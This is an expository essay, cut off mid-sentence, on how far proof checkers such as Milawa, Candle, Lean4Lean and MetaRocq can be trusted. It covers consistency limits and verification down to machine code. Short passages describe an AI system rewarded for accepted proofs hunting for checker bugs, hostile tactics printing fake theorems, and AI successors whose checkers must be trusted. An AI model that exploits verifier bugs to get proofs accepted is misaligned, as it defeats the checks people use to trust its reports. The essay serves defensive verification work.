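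Suppose T proves that its checker is correct, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs in T, and also that the checker never accepts a proof of False. If T is consistent, the second property follows from the first. But the two properties together don't imply that T is consistent, because the checker could reject a valid proof of False. So proving them does not amount to T proving its own consistency, which would make T inconsistent by Gödel's theorem.

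Write Acc(A) for "the checker accepts some proof of A". Correctness is the claim that Acc(A) → □A for every A. When A is ⊥, this gives

¬□⊥ → ¬Acc(⊥).

If T is consistent, a correct checker never accepts a proof of False. Deriving ¬□⊥ from ¬Acc(⊥) requires the converse of correctness, □A → Acc(A), which holds if the checker accepts every genuine proof. We only need the case where A is ⊥, namely that if T proves False, the checker accepts some proof of it. If T proves both this case and ¬Acc(⊥), then T proves its own consistency. This argument doesn't use correctness.

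An example shows why the extra premise matters. Take a correct checker that accepts every genuine proof in T, and add an instruction to reject any proof whose last line is False. The new checker is still correct, because it accepts nothing that the old one rejected. It also never accepts a proof of False, and T can prove this from the program's code. This is no evidence that T is consistent, because if T were inconsistent, the new checker would still accept proofs of every absurdity except False itself, including 0 = 1. T can't prove that the new checker accepts every genuine proof, because that is true only if False has no proof, which means that T is consistent.

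A developer could therefore publish a machine-checked proof that a checker never accepts a proof of False without showing anything about the consistency of the checker's formal system. Readers would need to ask which valid proofs the checker rejects.

### Relative consistency

Logicians usually prove that T is consistent if some other theory is. One method is to translate T's language into the language of a theory S so that every theorem of T becomes a theorem of S. A contradiction in T would then become a contradiction in S. Another method is to build a model of T inside S, which is a collection of objects in which all of T's theorems are true. Harrison used this method to prove that HOL Light's logic is consistent, working in a version of HOL with an extra axiom. Such proofs give anyone who already accepts S a good reason to accept that T is consistent, but someone who doubts T will usually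 doubt a stronger S at least as much.

Carneiro gave such a proof for Lean in his 2019 thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean* (abstract in Broekhoff 2025, *Don’t trust, verify*). The proof uses ZFC together with *inaccessible cardinals*. An inaccessible cardinal is an uncountable size that we can't reach from smaller sizes by taking all the subsets of a set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. The sets built up below an inaccessible cardinal form a model of ZFC, so if ZFC proved that such a cardinal exists, it would prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent.

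Lean needs these large collections because its types belong to *universes*, each of which contains the one before. The model interprets each Lean type as a set and each of the larger universes as the collection of all sets below some inaccessible cardinal. It interprets a statement as a set with at most one element. A true statement has one element, and False is the empty set. Carneiro proved that if a term has a given type in Lean, the term's interpretation is an element of the type's interpretation. A proof of False would therefore give an element of the empty set, which is impossible.

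A single Lean proof mentions only finitely many universes, so finitely many inaccessible cardinals are enough to interpret it. Lean's theory is therefore consistent if ZFC remains consistent when we add, for each finite n, the axiom "there are n inaccessible cardinals". *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?* (Rute, 2025) states the assumption as this list of axioms, which is slightly weaker than one axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. *Consistency of the Predicative Calculus of Cumulative Inductive Constructions (pCuIC)* (2017) assumes the stronger axiom in a similar proof for a related type theory.

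No fixed number of inaccessible cardinals is enough to prove Lean consistent. For every n, Lean can build a model of ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals. If that set theory could prove Lean consistent, it could also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

The problem remains without the axiom of choice. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) shows that Lean's theory without choice can still prove the consistency of ZF, which is ZFC minus choice. Logicians had expected it to be much weaker than ZF. The proof assumes only excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false, and uses just two universes above the universe of statements. The difficult step was obtaining a set from a proof that exactly one set fits some description, which Carneiro did by finding a recursion that computes the set. About 2,000 lines of Lean code check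 the argument. By Gödel's theorem, ZF can't prove that even this part of Lean's theory is consistent.

The thesis describes Lean as it was in 2019. Carneiro writes that most of Lean 4's additions to the kernel, such as fast arithmetic, are only abbreviations as far as the theory is concerned. But nested inductive types and the new equality rule for structures change the theory significantly, so his proof no longer applies directly. He adds that Sebastian Ullrich's dissertation on Lean 4 covers some of the changes. A complete argument would have to cover every rule that Lean 4 uses.

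### From consistency to truth

Ozdemir (2023) asked on the Lean forum whether Lean's theory is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Carneiro answered that it is consistent relative to set theory with inaccessible cardinals, and Ozdemir asked how soundness and consistency are related. Soundness implies consistency, because a sound theory can't prove False, but a consistent theory can still prove other statements that aren't true.

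Let U be ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". If ZFC is consistent, so is U, because a contradiction in U would give a proof in ZFC that ZFC is consistent. But U then proves a falsehood, that a contradiction can be derived in ZFC, and a correct checker for U would accept the proof. *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, by Bresolin and Mamino, uses this example to argue that two theories can be equally safe from contradiction while only one deserves belief.

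Bresolin and Mamino ask what a mathematician who accepts ZFC with inaccessible cardinals should conclude from a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. Knowing that Lean is consistent isn't enough to accept the conjecture, since Lean could be consistent and still, like U, prove false statements about numbers. But they show that Lean proves a sentence of second-order arithmetic exactly when that set theory does, so the mathematician can accept the conjecture. Sentences of second-order arithmetic can refer to all whole numbers and all sets of whole numbers, but not to all functions on the real numbers.

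The argument builds a model of each theory inside the other and shows that both models have the same whole numbers. If Lean proves the twin prime conjecture, then the conjecture holds for the numbers in Carneiro's model of Lean. Set theory proves that those numbers behave exactly like its own, so it proves the conjecture too. Bresolin has formalized the other direction, from set theory to Lean, in Lean 4. In principle, a program could use this result to translate Lean proofs about arithmetic into set theory, where an independent system could check them, but somebody would first have to formalize Carneiro's model there.

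The mathematician still has to believe that whatever ZFC with inaccessible cardinals proves about whole numbers is true. No checker can justify that belief, and report soundness doesn't require it.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

An AI system that reports theorems might replace its checker with a faster one, or design a better successor. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* describes the kind of trust this seems to require, in which the original system should be able to prove that its successors' conclusions will be true. If the successor also works in T, the original needs to prove □A → A for every statement A that the successor might report.

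Martin Löb proved in 1955 that this is impossible for a consistent T. His theorem states:

If T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

The proof follows the table above, but replaces ⊥ with A and G with a sentence S for which T proves S ↔ (□S → A). The same five lines then end in □S → □A. Together with the assumption □A → A, this gives □S → A, which is equivalent to S. So T proves S, then □S by P1, and then A. Gödel's second theorem is the special case where A is ⊥, since □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥.

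For example, nobody knows whether T proves Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if T proves the conjecture itself. A theory that could prove such a sentence for every statement would prove every statement, including False. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

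The obstacle arises only when the original system must trust the successor's results without seeing their proofs. If the successor provides a proof of A, the original system can check it and conclude A without any general principle. Alternatively, the successor could use a weaker theory. For example, ZFC can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, so a system that works in ZFC could trust a successor that works in Peano arithmetic. But that successor would need its own successor to use a still weaker theory, and the reports would become less complete with each generation.

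### A weaker condition that is enough

For report soundness, it is enough for the original system to prove that the new checker accepts only statements the old checker could also have accepted, given a suitable proof. The system doesn't need to prove that the new checker's verdicts are true. The sufficient condition is a claim about two programs, much like correctness, so Löb's theorem doesn't rule out proving it. If the condition holds at every replacement, every reported statement still has a proof in T, and the theory never has to get weaker. The theorem prover Milawa replaces its own checker under a condition of this kind.

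Suppose T proves that every statement the new checker accepts has a proof that the old checker would accept. If the new checker accepts A, T can verify that run, so T proves that an old-style proof of A exists. That proof really does exist if T is *1-consistent*, but consistency alone doesn't guarantee it. Roughly, T is 1-consistent if it never wrongly proves that something with a mechanically checkable property exists.

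The theory U proves that ZFC is inconsistent, and hence that every statement has a proof in ZFC and therefore in U. So U proves that a program that accepts everything meets the condition for replacing U's checker. After the replacement, the system would report every statement in the language, even though U is consistent and its original checker was correct.

Designers can avoid relying on 1-consistency by writing a translation program that always halts and turns any proof the new checker accepts into one the old checker accepts. T then has to prove that the translation always works, not just that an old-style proof exists. If the translation failed for some particular proof, running it and both checkers would reveal the failure. T could then prove that the failure occurred, contradicting its own theorem. So if T is consistent, the translation never fails. A doubtful user can also run the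 translation on any report and check the result with the old checker.

### Why a sound system must sometimes give no answer

Logic also limits how many questions a system can answer. As the first section said, a program can list the theorems of a theory with enough arithmetic but can't decide, for every statement, whether it is a theorem. Logicians call such a set of theorems *semi-decidable*. A program that could decide provability could also solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

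Assume that T is 1-consistent, and let H be the statement "program M eventually stops on input i". If M stops, T proves H, because the completed run can be checked step by step in T. If M never stops, H is a false statement that a completed run exists, and a 1-consistent theory proves no false statement of this kind. So T proves H exactly when M stops on i, and a method for deciding which statements T proves would also decide which programs stop.

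Listing the unprovable statements is no easier. If one program could list all the theorems and another could list all the unprovable statements, we could decide whether a given statement is provable by running both programs and waiting for it to appear on one of the lists.

People can still show that particular statements are unprovable, often by building a model, as with Peirce's law in the toy system. *Global Choice without Excluded Middle in Dependent Type Theory* (Park, 2026) does this for excluded middle. Lean's library derives excluded middle from a strong form of the axiom of choice and an axiom that equivalent statements are equal. In Park's model, each statement becomes true at some stage 0, 1, 2, …, or never. The axiom of choice holds, but "p or not p" may hold only from the stage at which p becomes true, and no single stage is late enough for every p. Choice therefore doesn't imply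 excluded middle in a theory like Lean's that lacks the axiom about equivalent statements. But no program can find a demonstration like this for every unprovable statement.

A time limit doesn't help either. If we could compute, from any statement, an upper bound on the length of its shortest proof, if it has one, we could try every string up to that length and decide whether the statement is provable. No program can decide this for every statement, so no program can compute such a bound, and there is no general point at which we can stop searching and conclude that no proof exists. A system that has report soundness and stops on every input will therefore miss some theorems. A system that keeps searching until it finds a proof can eventually report every theorem, but it will run forever on some statements.

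## Proof checkers verified down to machine code

People can prove that a checking program's source code accepts only theorems, but the computer runs machine code. A compiler produces the machine code from the source code, and a runtime system manages its memory, input and output. A mistake in either could make the computer report a false statement as a theorem even if the source code is correct. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) therefore divides the work into three parts: proving that the logic is sound, that the source code follows the logic, and that the runtime executes the source code correctly.

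Designers of proof assistants had mostly not attempted the third part because it is so large. The soundness of an LCF-style prover depends on at most a few thousand lines of its own code, but the source code of a typical OCaml or Lisp system is 15 to 50 megabytes. Two projects, Milawa and Candle, have nevertheless joined all three parts in a single machine-checked theorem.

### How Milawa replaces its own checker

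Jared Davis designed Milawa as a simplified version of ACL2, a theorem prover that engineers use to verify hardware. Milawa's logic describes recursive functions on natural numbers, symbols and ordered pairs, and most of these functions also run as Lisp programs. The proof checker is such a function, so Milawa can prove theorems about a proof checker and then run it.

The kernel is 1,700 lines of Lisp. The first 800 define the original checker, which Davis calls level 1. It accepts only the primitive rules of the logic, so its proofs are long. For example, suppose a proof has established A ∨ B ("A or B") and the next step requires B ∨ A. One primitive rule provides ¬A ∨ A ("not A, or A") for any statement A. Another, called cut, infers Y ∨ Z from X ∨ Y and ¬X ∨ Z. Applying cut to A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ A gives B ∨ A. A level 1 proof has to repeat both steps every time it swaps the sides of an "or".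 The level 2 checker accepts the swap as a single step and adds 25 other rules of a similar kind.

A kernel command called `switch` replaces the current checker with a new one. The command works only if the user has already proved a *fidelity claim* about the new checker:

> If the new checker accepts some x as a proof of A, then there is a p that the level 1 checker accepts as a proof of A.

So the new checker may accept shorter proofs but no new theorems. To prove the claim, Davis wrote a function for each new rule that builds the corresponding level 1 steps. For the swap, the function takes a proof of A ∨ B and returns a longer proof that ends with the two steps above. He then proved that each function always produces a valid proof with the right conclusion. The fidelity claim is only that p exists, but these functions also construct it.

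Once the level 1 checker has accepted the proof of the fidelity claim for level 2, the kernel uses the level 2 checker for all later proofs, including the proof of the fidelity claim for level 3. Every fidelity claim refers back to level 1, so the guarantee is no weaker at higher levels. Levels 3 to 10 add rules for equality, splitting a goal into cases, and rewriting expressions. Level 11 adds all of Milawa's remaining tactics, which makes the checker a theorem prover that can run a whole sequence of tactics as one step of a proof.

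Davis used so many levels because a direct proof of the final claim from the primitive rules would have been too big. Davis and Myreen illustrate this with a theorem about the part of Milawa that evaluates expressions. They had Milawa build a proof of it for each level. The table gives the results for some levels, with size measured in ordered pairs, the units from which Milawa builds its data.

| Level | Size of proof (millions of pairs) | Time to check |
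|---|---|---|
| 1 | construction failed after using 25 GB of memory | – |
| 2 | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 4 | 1,117 | 47 minutes |
| 7 | 222 | 31 minutes |
| 11 | 27 | 2.7 minutes |

Even the step from level 1 to level 2 took 4,188 theorems, whose proofs fill 1.7 gigabytes. All the levels together took 13,563 theorems and 8.4 gigabytes of proofs.

The fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, but after the switch the computer runs a Lisp program, so the kernel has to make sure the two match. It creates the program from the same definition as the function and prevents users from redefining kernel functions. A few functions in the logic have no Lisp program that computes them. For example, Milawa has no symbol for "there exists", so it expresses the fidelity claim using a function that returns a level 1 proof of A if there is one. No program can compute that function for every A, so its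 Lisp version stops with an error.

### Verifying Milawa's kernel and runtime

Because of the eleven levels, trusting Milawa requires trusting only its kernel. Davis and Myreen verified the kernel with HOL4, an LCF-style prover closely related to HOL Light. They first defined in HOL4 what it means for a Milawa statement to be true, and proved that Milawa's rules derive only true statements. Definitions were harder to handle than the rules because each new function adds an axiom. If a user could define f(x) = 1 + f(x), then f(0) would equal 1 + f(0), which contradicts the theorem that no a equals 1 + a. Milawa therefore requires a proof that every recursive definition terminates, and the HOL4 proof shows that a function satisfying the definition then exists. Davis and Myreen next proved that the kernel's source code follows the logic.

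The runtime is a new Lisp system called Jitawa, which had to be simple enough to verify and fast enough to handle gigabytes of proofs. It has to compile functions while it runs, since `switch` introduces checkers that didn't exist when the program started. Jitawa consists of 8,200 verified machine instructions, plus about 400 unverified lines of C and assembly that set up memory and start the verified part.

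The verification uses a mathematical model, written in HOL4, of part of x86, the instruction set that most desktop processors use. Davis and Myreen proved that certain short sequences of instructions carry out basic Lisp operations, such as adding two numbers or taking the first element of a pair. A tool then combined these sequences into larger programs and produced a proof for each program. Jitawa's compiler translates Lisp into a small set of intermediate instructions and stores each one as machine code that carries it out. The code for removing the top item from the stack, for example, is seven bytes long. After verifying the code for each intermediate instruction, Davis and Myreen could prove that any sequence of these instructions runs correctly.

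HOL4 then combined these results into one theorem. In plain words, its clauses are:

- *For every input*, whatever definitions, proofs and `switch` commands it contains,
- *if* an x86 processor that behaves like the model starts running Jitawa with enough memory, and Jitawa receives the kernel's source code followed by that input,
- *then* the run ends,
- *and* it either ends with an error message or prints its results followed by the word SUCCESS,
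- *and* in the second case every formula that it reports as a theorem is true.

The error message covers both invalid proofs and practical limits, such as running out of memory or reaching a number above about a billion. A version of Jitawa that always stopped with an error would therefore also satisfy the theorem. Davis and Myreen ruled this out by running the program, which completes all eleven levels without an error.

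Milawa also rules out fidelity claims that are provable but false, because everything its logic proves is true. So when the level 11 checker accepts a statement, a level 1 proof of it exists, although it may be far too long to write down.

Developing and verifying Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years. Running through all the levels takes five days on Jitawa, roughly eight times as long as on CCL, a fast unverified Lisp system. According to Kookamara, which hosts Milawa's project page, the prover is still available in the ACL2 Books, the library distributed for ACL2. Milawa has mainly influenced later research. Davis and Myreen expected a similar project to be considerably harder for a mainstream prover, since Milawa's logic is weak and unusually close to its programming language.

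### Harrison's two consistency proofs

HOL Light has a much stronger logic, and mathematicians use it. John Harrison began to verify it in 2006, using HOL Light itself because he knew it best. He worried most about the code that renames variables. Harrison reports that almost all the implementation bugs in HOL Light and its relatives had involved variable renaming. He also mentions a theorem prover that was thought to have solved an open problem, until people traced the "solution" to a bug in the prover.

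HOL Light could prove a false theorem if its kernel failed to rename variables when necessary. It treats two variables as different if their types differ, even when they have the same name. For example, a function can take a truth value x and return a different variable, also called x, of an unspecified type α. The function ignores its input, so HOL Light can prove that applying it to y gives the second x. The rule INST_TYPE can then replace α with the type of truth values. If the kernel doesn't rename anything, the two variables become the same, and the function now returns its input. The theorem becomes y = x for any truth values y and x, which implies that true equals false. To prevent this, the kernel renames one of the variables, and Harrison proved that a detailed model of the renaming code works.

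He also wanted to prove the logic consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that HOL Light can't prove its own full logic consistent unless that logic is inconsistent, so he proved two related results instead.

For one of them, he added an axiom. Harrison's proof interprets each HOL type as a set. HOL Light assumes an infinite type, and for every type it has another whose values correspond to the first type's subsets. A model of the logic therefore needs an infinite set, the set of its subsets, the set of *their* subsets, and so on, all inside one larger collection. HOL Light can't prove that a large enough collection exists. Harrison's axiom says that there is a set larger than the set of whole numbers, and that whenever another set is smaller than this one, the set of that other set's subsets is smaller too. This is a mild assumption by the standards of set theory, since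 ZF can prove it, whereas Carneiro's proof for Lean needed inaccessible cardinals.

For the other result, Harrison removed the axiom that an infinite type exists. A finite set can then represent each type, and HOL Light can prove this weaker logic consistent with no added axioms. He points out that bugs in variable renaming usually lead to a contradiction whether or not there is an infinite type, so the proof for the weaker logic would expose them too.

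Harrison's model left out the rules for definitions and represented some features of OCaml only approximately. In particular, it didn't cover mutable strings, which a hostile program can use to alter a theorem.

### From Harrison's proofs to Candle

In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues extended the proof to definitions, which had once made HOL inconsistent. Early versions let users define a constant c to be true exactly when the type α has at least two different values. The type α appears in this definition but not in the type of c, which is a truth value. Users could therefore prove that c is false by replacing α with a type that has one value, and that c is true by replacing it with a type that has two. The repaired rule rejects such definitions, and Kumar and colleagues proved that the rules HOL Light now uses are sound.

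Harrison constructed one particular universe of sets for his proof, but the proof in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* works with any universe that has the required properties. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Kumar showed that HOL has a model within HOL if set theory does, and he and Benja Fallenstein later showed that a simpler axiom is enough to provide the model of set theory.

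Candle extends this work to a complete theorem prover. It is a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, a dialect of ML with a verified compiler. Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2022) verified Candle in HOL4, connecting the meaning of a theorem to the machine code in several steps.

| Link in the chain | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|
| Meaning to inference rules | Each rule of higher-order logic, including those for definitions, leads from valid statements to valid statements |
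| Inference rules to kernel functions | The kernel functions, written as mathematical functions in HOL4, return only theorems that the rules can derive |
| Kernel functions to source code | The CakeML program computes the same results as those functions |
| Kernel code to the whole prover | Code that a user enters can obtain theorems only through the kernel |
| Source code to machine code | The compiled program behaves as the source code says |

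In *HOL with Definitions*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues had already established the first three links for a kernel. They generated the CakeML program from the functions in HOL4, together with a proof that the two agree, rather than writing the program by hand and verifying it afterwards.

The fourth link matters because tactics run alongside the kernel, as in other LCF-style systems. Candle lets users enter new code while it runs, so the proof has to cover every program they might enter. Candle accepts the same variant of OCaml syntax as HOL Light, but Candle's correctness theorem rules out forging theorems with `Obj.magic` or by overwriting text.

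Running new code also requires a compiler inside the running prover. Sewell and Myreen added an operation to CakeML, mainly for Candle, that lets a program compile and execute code it receives while running. The CakeML developers didn't need an unverified compiler to produce the verified one, because they ran the compiler on its own source code inside HOL's logic. This produced a machine-code compiler and a proof that it does what the source code says.

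Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar (2025), in *Candle*, give an extended account of the project. Their final theorem covers everything that the running program exports as a theorem. With its main assumptions spelled out, it says roughly this:

Every theorem that Candle's kernel prints is true in every model of higher-order logic that satisfies the definitions and axioms printed with it, provided that three assumptions hold. The processor must follow the model of its instruction set, the program must start correctly, and the external code for input and output must behave as specified.

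Verification also lets developers extend the kernel without enlarging the trusted base. *Fast, Verified Computation for Candle* (Abrahamsson and Myreen) adds a function for fast evaluation to Candle's kernel and extends the soundness proof to cover it. *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues) then adds the same method to HOL4, making computations there about ten times faster. But HOL4 has no soundness proof down to machine code, so its users have to trust the new code.

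Candle took much longer to develop than Milawa. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* lists preparatory papers going back to 2013, nine years before the prover itself, and the verified compiler was a large project of its own. People can download Candle and run it on an ordinary Linux machine. CakeML's *Publications* shows that the wider project was still producing papers in 2026.

### A verified checker for Isabelle

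Isabelle has a small core logic in which several others, including higher-order logic, can be defined. In 2021 Tobias Nipkow and Simon Roßkopf formalized this core logic in Isabelle itself, wrote a checker for Isabelle's proof objects, and proved that the checker accepts only what the core logic's rules can derive. This is the relevant theorem for a system meant to guarantee only report soundness. Nipkow and Roßkopf didn't try to prove that the logic is consistent, so they needed no additional axiom about sets.

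Nipkow and Roßkopf connected the checker to Isabelle and used it to check proofs from several logics and libraries, although they describe it as inefficient. Their guarantee doesn't extend to machine code. Isabelle translated their definitions into an executable program, and Davis and Myreen noted in 2015 that this kind of translation doesn't carry the correctness proof over to the resulting program. Users therefore have to trust the translation, the compiler and the runtime.

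### What users still have to trust

Even Milawa and Candle depend on a physical computer. Their theorems describe a model of a processor. The model may contain mistakes, and real chips may have faults. Stray particles can also flip bits in memory, but Harrison notes that established techniques control such errors in critical systems. Running the check again on different hardware would catch most of these errors.

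The operating system has to load the program, protect its memory from other programs, and pass data in and out. Jitawa reads its input through the standard C function `fgets`, and the proof assumes that this function returns the next part of the input. Davis and Myreen say that the operating system almost surely has bugs, though few are likely to turn a rejected proof into an accepted one by accident. An attacker who controls the operating system could make the screen show anything.

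The display can also mislead people when all the software works. Candle's correctness theorem covers only what the kernel sends through its own output channel, which a user reaches with the command `Kernel.print_thm`. By default, this output goes to standard output, where ordinary programs also print. A hostile tactic could therefore print a line that looks like a theorem without violating the correctness theorem. Someone who uses Candle to filter AI-written proofs should send the kernel's channel to a separate file and publish only what arrives there. Readers also need the context that `Kernel.print_thm` prints with the theorem, because it shows which definitions and axioms the result depends on.

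People also have to read the correctness theorem carefully. Davis and Myreen acknowledge that they may have made a mistake in a definition, such as the definition of when a Milawa formula is true. If that definition counted every formula as true, the theorem would still hold but would be worthless.

HOL4 can prove Milawa's logic sound without any new axiom, because higher-order logic is much stronger. Candle implements the same logic as HOL4, so proving its consistency in HOL4 takes a further assumption, in this case that a larger universe of sets exists. But the proofs linking Candle's machine code to its inference rules are about what a program does, and they don't need that assumption. Someone who doubts it can still conclude that every theorem Candle prints has a proof in higher-order logic, which is report soundness.

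### The circularity objection

HOL4 checked the proofs about Milawa and Candle, and HOL Light checked Harrison's proofs about HOL Light. A bug in either prover might have allowed it to accept a false statement of correctness. Verifying HOL4 with a second prover would leave the same possibility of a bug in the second prover.

Harrison gives two replies. First, he thinks it unlikely that a bug nobody had noticed in other work would happen to affect the proof of consistency. This is persuasive when the people writing the proof are honest and aren't looking for bugs. It is less persuasive if an AI system wrote the proof, particularly if its developers rewarded it for every proof the checker accepted, because the system might have found the bug by searching for it.

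His second reply is that a different program can check the same proof. Steven Obua's work lets HOL Light record its proofs in a form that Isabelle can check. Isabelle's version of higher-order logic is similar, but its code has a very different structure, so it probably doesn't have the same bugs. A false result would then have to pass both checks. Re-checking is harder for the larger projects. In 2015, Davis and Myreen wrote that tools for moving proofs between HOL4, HOL Light and Isabelle struggled once proof scripts reached tens of thousands of lines.

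Davis and Myreen add that a small independent checker, the sceptic's usual alternative, has similar weaknesses. It also runs on an operating system and a processor, usually needs a compiler, and relies on somebody's understanding of the logic. They are right that these doubts apply to every checker, but there is less to examine in a small one.

Trying to verify a kernel can also be informative to someone who distrusts the final theorem. Davis and Myreen found no soundness bugs in Milawa's kernel, but they found two minor mistakes. One was an omission from a table that records how many inputs each function takes, and the other let the kernel accept definitions with malformed lists of inputs. Both were visible in the text of Davis's dissertation, but many careful readers had missed them, even though he had deliberately kept the program simple. Anyone can confirm such mistakes by reading the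 code, without trusting HOL4.

Carneiro designed Metamath Zero to make the last program in the chain as easy to trust as possible. It keeps Metamath's simple style but stores proofs in a format that a computer can process quickly, and he reported that it checked Metamath's main library of set theory in less than 200 milliseconds. His larger aim is to prove, in Metamath Zero, that the machine code of its own checker accepts only valid proofs. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the claim is only about a program. Other proof assistants could then translate their proofs into Metamath Zero and rely on its checker. The self-check would be circular if nobody else checked the proof, but the rules are simple enough for a sceptic to write a second checker and run it on the same proof.

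## Verified type checkers for Rocq and Lean, and what they leave out

OpenAI's formal proofs of 2026 are in Lean, whose official kernel is a C++ program with no correctness proof like Candle's. Two projects are working towards such a proof, MetaRocq (formerly MetaCoq) for Rocq and Carneiro's Lean4Lean for Lean. Each combines a type checker, a mathematical description of the typing rules, and proofs that connect the two, but neither covers a whole kernel. In July 2026, a researcher found a way to make Lean's kernel accept a proof of False. The bug was in a feature that Lean4Lean had implemented but not verified.

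### Why these systems are harder to verify

To decide whether a rule applies, HOL Light's kernel only has to compare terms, allowing for renamed variables, and never has to run a program. If a proof needs the fact that 2 + 2 = 4, somebody derives it as a theorem.

The kernels of Rocq and Lean have to run programs, because they evaluate expressions inside types to test whether the types are definitionally equal. For example, Lean's kernel has to evaluate 2 + 2 before it can accept a value of type `Vector Nat (2 + 2)`, a list of 2 + 2 numbers, as one of type `Vector Nat 4`. A proof can contain any program in place of 2 + 2, so the kernel may have to run a long computation to check one step.

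Verifying such a kernel requires proving that evaluation never changes an expression's type and that different orders of evaluation don't give conflicting answers. It also requires justifying the kernel's shortcuts. For example, when a kernel compares f(a) with f(b), it may first test whether a equals b, which can save it from evaluating f.

Lean adds a difficulty by treating any two proofs of the same statement as definitionally equal. To apply this rule, the equality test must infer an expression's type, but type inference itself relies on the equality test. Rocq's basic equality test ignores types, which Carneiro says makes MetaRocq's theory far simpler.

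### What MetaRocq proves and assumes

Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues reported in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) that people had found about one critical bug a year in the kernel of Coq, now Rocq. One of these bugs, a missing substitution in the code for pattern matching, allowed a proof of False. They wrote that such bugs are unlikely to affect honest work, but that a malicious developer could exploit them to fake a formalization.

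The team defined a slightly simplified version of Coq's core language, called PCUIC, and wrote a type checker for it in Coq. They proved that whenever the checker accepts a term as having a given type, the typing rules of PCUIC also give the term that type. The rules take up only a few pages, although the whole project was already more than 50,000 lines long.

Separating the rules from the program lets the rules stay simple while the program uses faster methods. For example, Rocq's types belong to universes, and a proof may require one universe to be below another. Under the rules, these requirements are consistent if we can number the universes so that every requirement holds. The checker instead builds a graph of the requirements and looks for a cycle, such as u below v and v below u. A developer can switch to a faster cycle search and prove it correct without changing the rules.

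The proof assumes *strong normalization*, which means that evaluating a well-typed expression always ends, whatever order the steps come in. The checker needs this because its equality test evaluates expressions and might otherwise run forever. Rocq can't prove strong normalization for its own full theory if that theory is consistent. Given strong normalization, a proof of False that used no axioms would evaluate to a basic value of type False, and there are none. A proof of strong normalization would therefore lead to a proof of consistency, which would contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. In 1997 Bruno Barras and Benjamin Werner proved normalization in Coq for a smaller theory without inductive types, and built a certified proof assistant for it, according to *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023).

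In 2020 the team also assumed several other properties of the theory, including that evaluation preserves types. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (Sozeau, 2021) lists type preservation among the results the project had proved. It also describes the checker as complete, meaning that it accepts every term that the rules of PCUIC allow. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2024) gives a longer account of the project. The correctness theorem in that paper still depends on strong normalization.

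Sozeau and colleagues describe this as moving from a trusted code base to a "trusted theory base". Logicians have studied theories like Rocq's for decades, and a few pages of rules are much easier to examine than a kernel. This is a real improvement, but it applies to PCUIC rather than to everything that Rocq users run. In 2020 the model left out:

- the module system, which packages definitions for reuse;
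- template polymorphism, an older mechanism that lets one inductive type serve several universes;
- the efficient equality tests that the real kernel uses.

MetaRocq also lacks the rule that a function f is definitionally equal to `fun x => f x`. Carneiro wrote in 2026 that MetaRocq could not yet check Rocq's standard library because it lacked this rule and template polymorphism.

MetaRocq also assumes without proof that Rocq's *guard checker* is correct. The guard checker accepts a recursive function only if each recursive call is on a smaller input. Without it, a user could define a function f from numbers to proofs of False by setting f(n) = f(n). This definition has the right type, and f(0) would be a proof of False. This is a serious omission because the guard checker has had soundness bugs.

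The verified checker runs efficiently only after Rocq translates it into a faster language. When its developers first tried this, the existing translator produced a program with type errors. They verified the central step of the translation, which removes types and proofs and leaves an untyped program. Users still have to trust the OCaml compiler, whereas Candle's theorem covers the machine code.

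### How Lean4Lean connects its checker to the typing rules

Carneiro, by contrast, first wrote a checker in Lean with all the features needed for real projects, then began to prove it correct. His 2024 paper reported only initial steps towards verification, but by 2026 he had verified the main body of the type checker.

Lean4Lean checks all of Mathlib and is between 20% and 50% slower than the C++ kernel. Carneiro measured 59 minutes for Lean4Lean on Mathlib, compared with 45 for the C++ kernel. He attributes the difference mainly to the Lean compiler and to how Lean represents data.

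The formal description of Lean's theory uses only six kinds of expression: variables, universes, named constants, applications of functions, functions, and "for all" types. Thirteen rules define one relation,

Γ ⊢ e ≡ e′ : α,

which means that e and e′ are definitionally equal expressions of type α, given the variables in Γ. An expression e has type α if it is equal to itself at that type, so the same rules cover both typing and equality.

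The checker uses a richer language with twelve kinds of expression, including compact numerals and local definitions. Carneiro therefore defined a relation that translates the checker's expressions into the simpler ones. For example, a compact numeral becomes the long form built from zero and successors. Only the proof uses this form, so the checker never has to build it.

He then stated what four central functions must do. The one that tests definitional equality may return "true" for two well-typed expressions only if their translations are equal according to the thirteen rules. Two others simplify expressions and must return an expression equal to the input. The fourth, `inferType`, must return a type that the rules allow. These requirements apply only when a function returns a result, so the checker is always allowed to stop with an error.

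### The claim for one function

When `inferType` receives a function, it calls `inferLambda`. Consider the Lean proof of Axiom 1 of the toy system, `fun (a : p) (b : q) => a`. To find its type, `inferLambda` does the following:

1. It checks that p is a type, and creates a new variable x₁ of type p to stand for a.
2. It checks that q is a type, and creates a new variable x₂ of type q to stand for b.
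3. It replaces a and b in the body with the new variables. The body is now x₁, which has type p.
4. It puts the inputs back in front of this type and returns p → (q → p).

It replaces all the variables in the body at once, because doing so after each input would be slow for functions with many inputs.

In words, Carneiro's theorem about `inferLambda` is:

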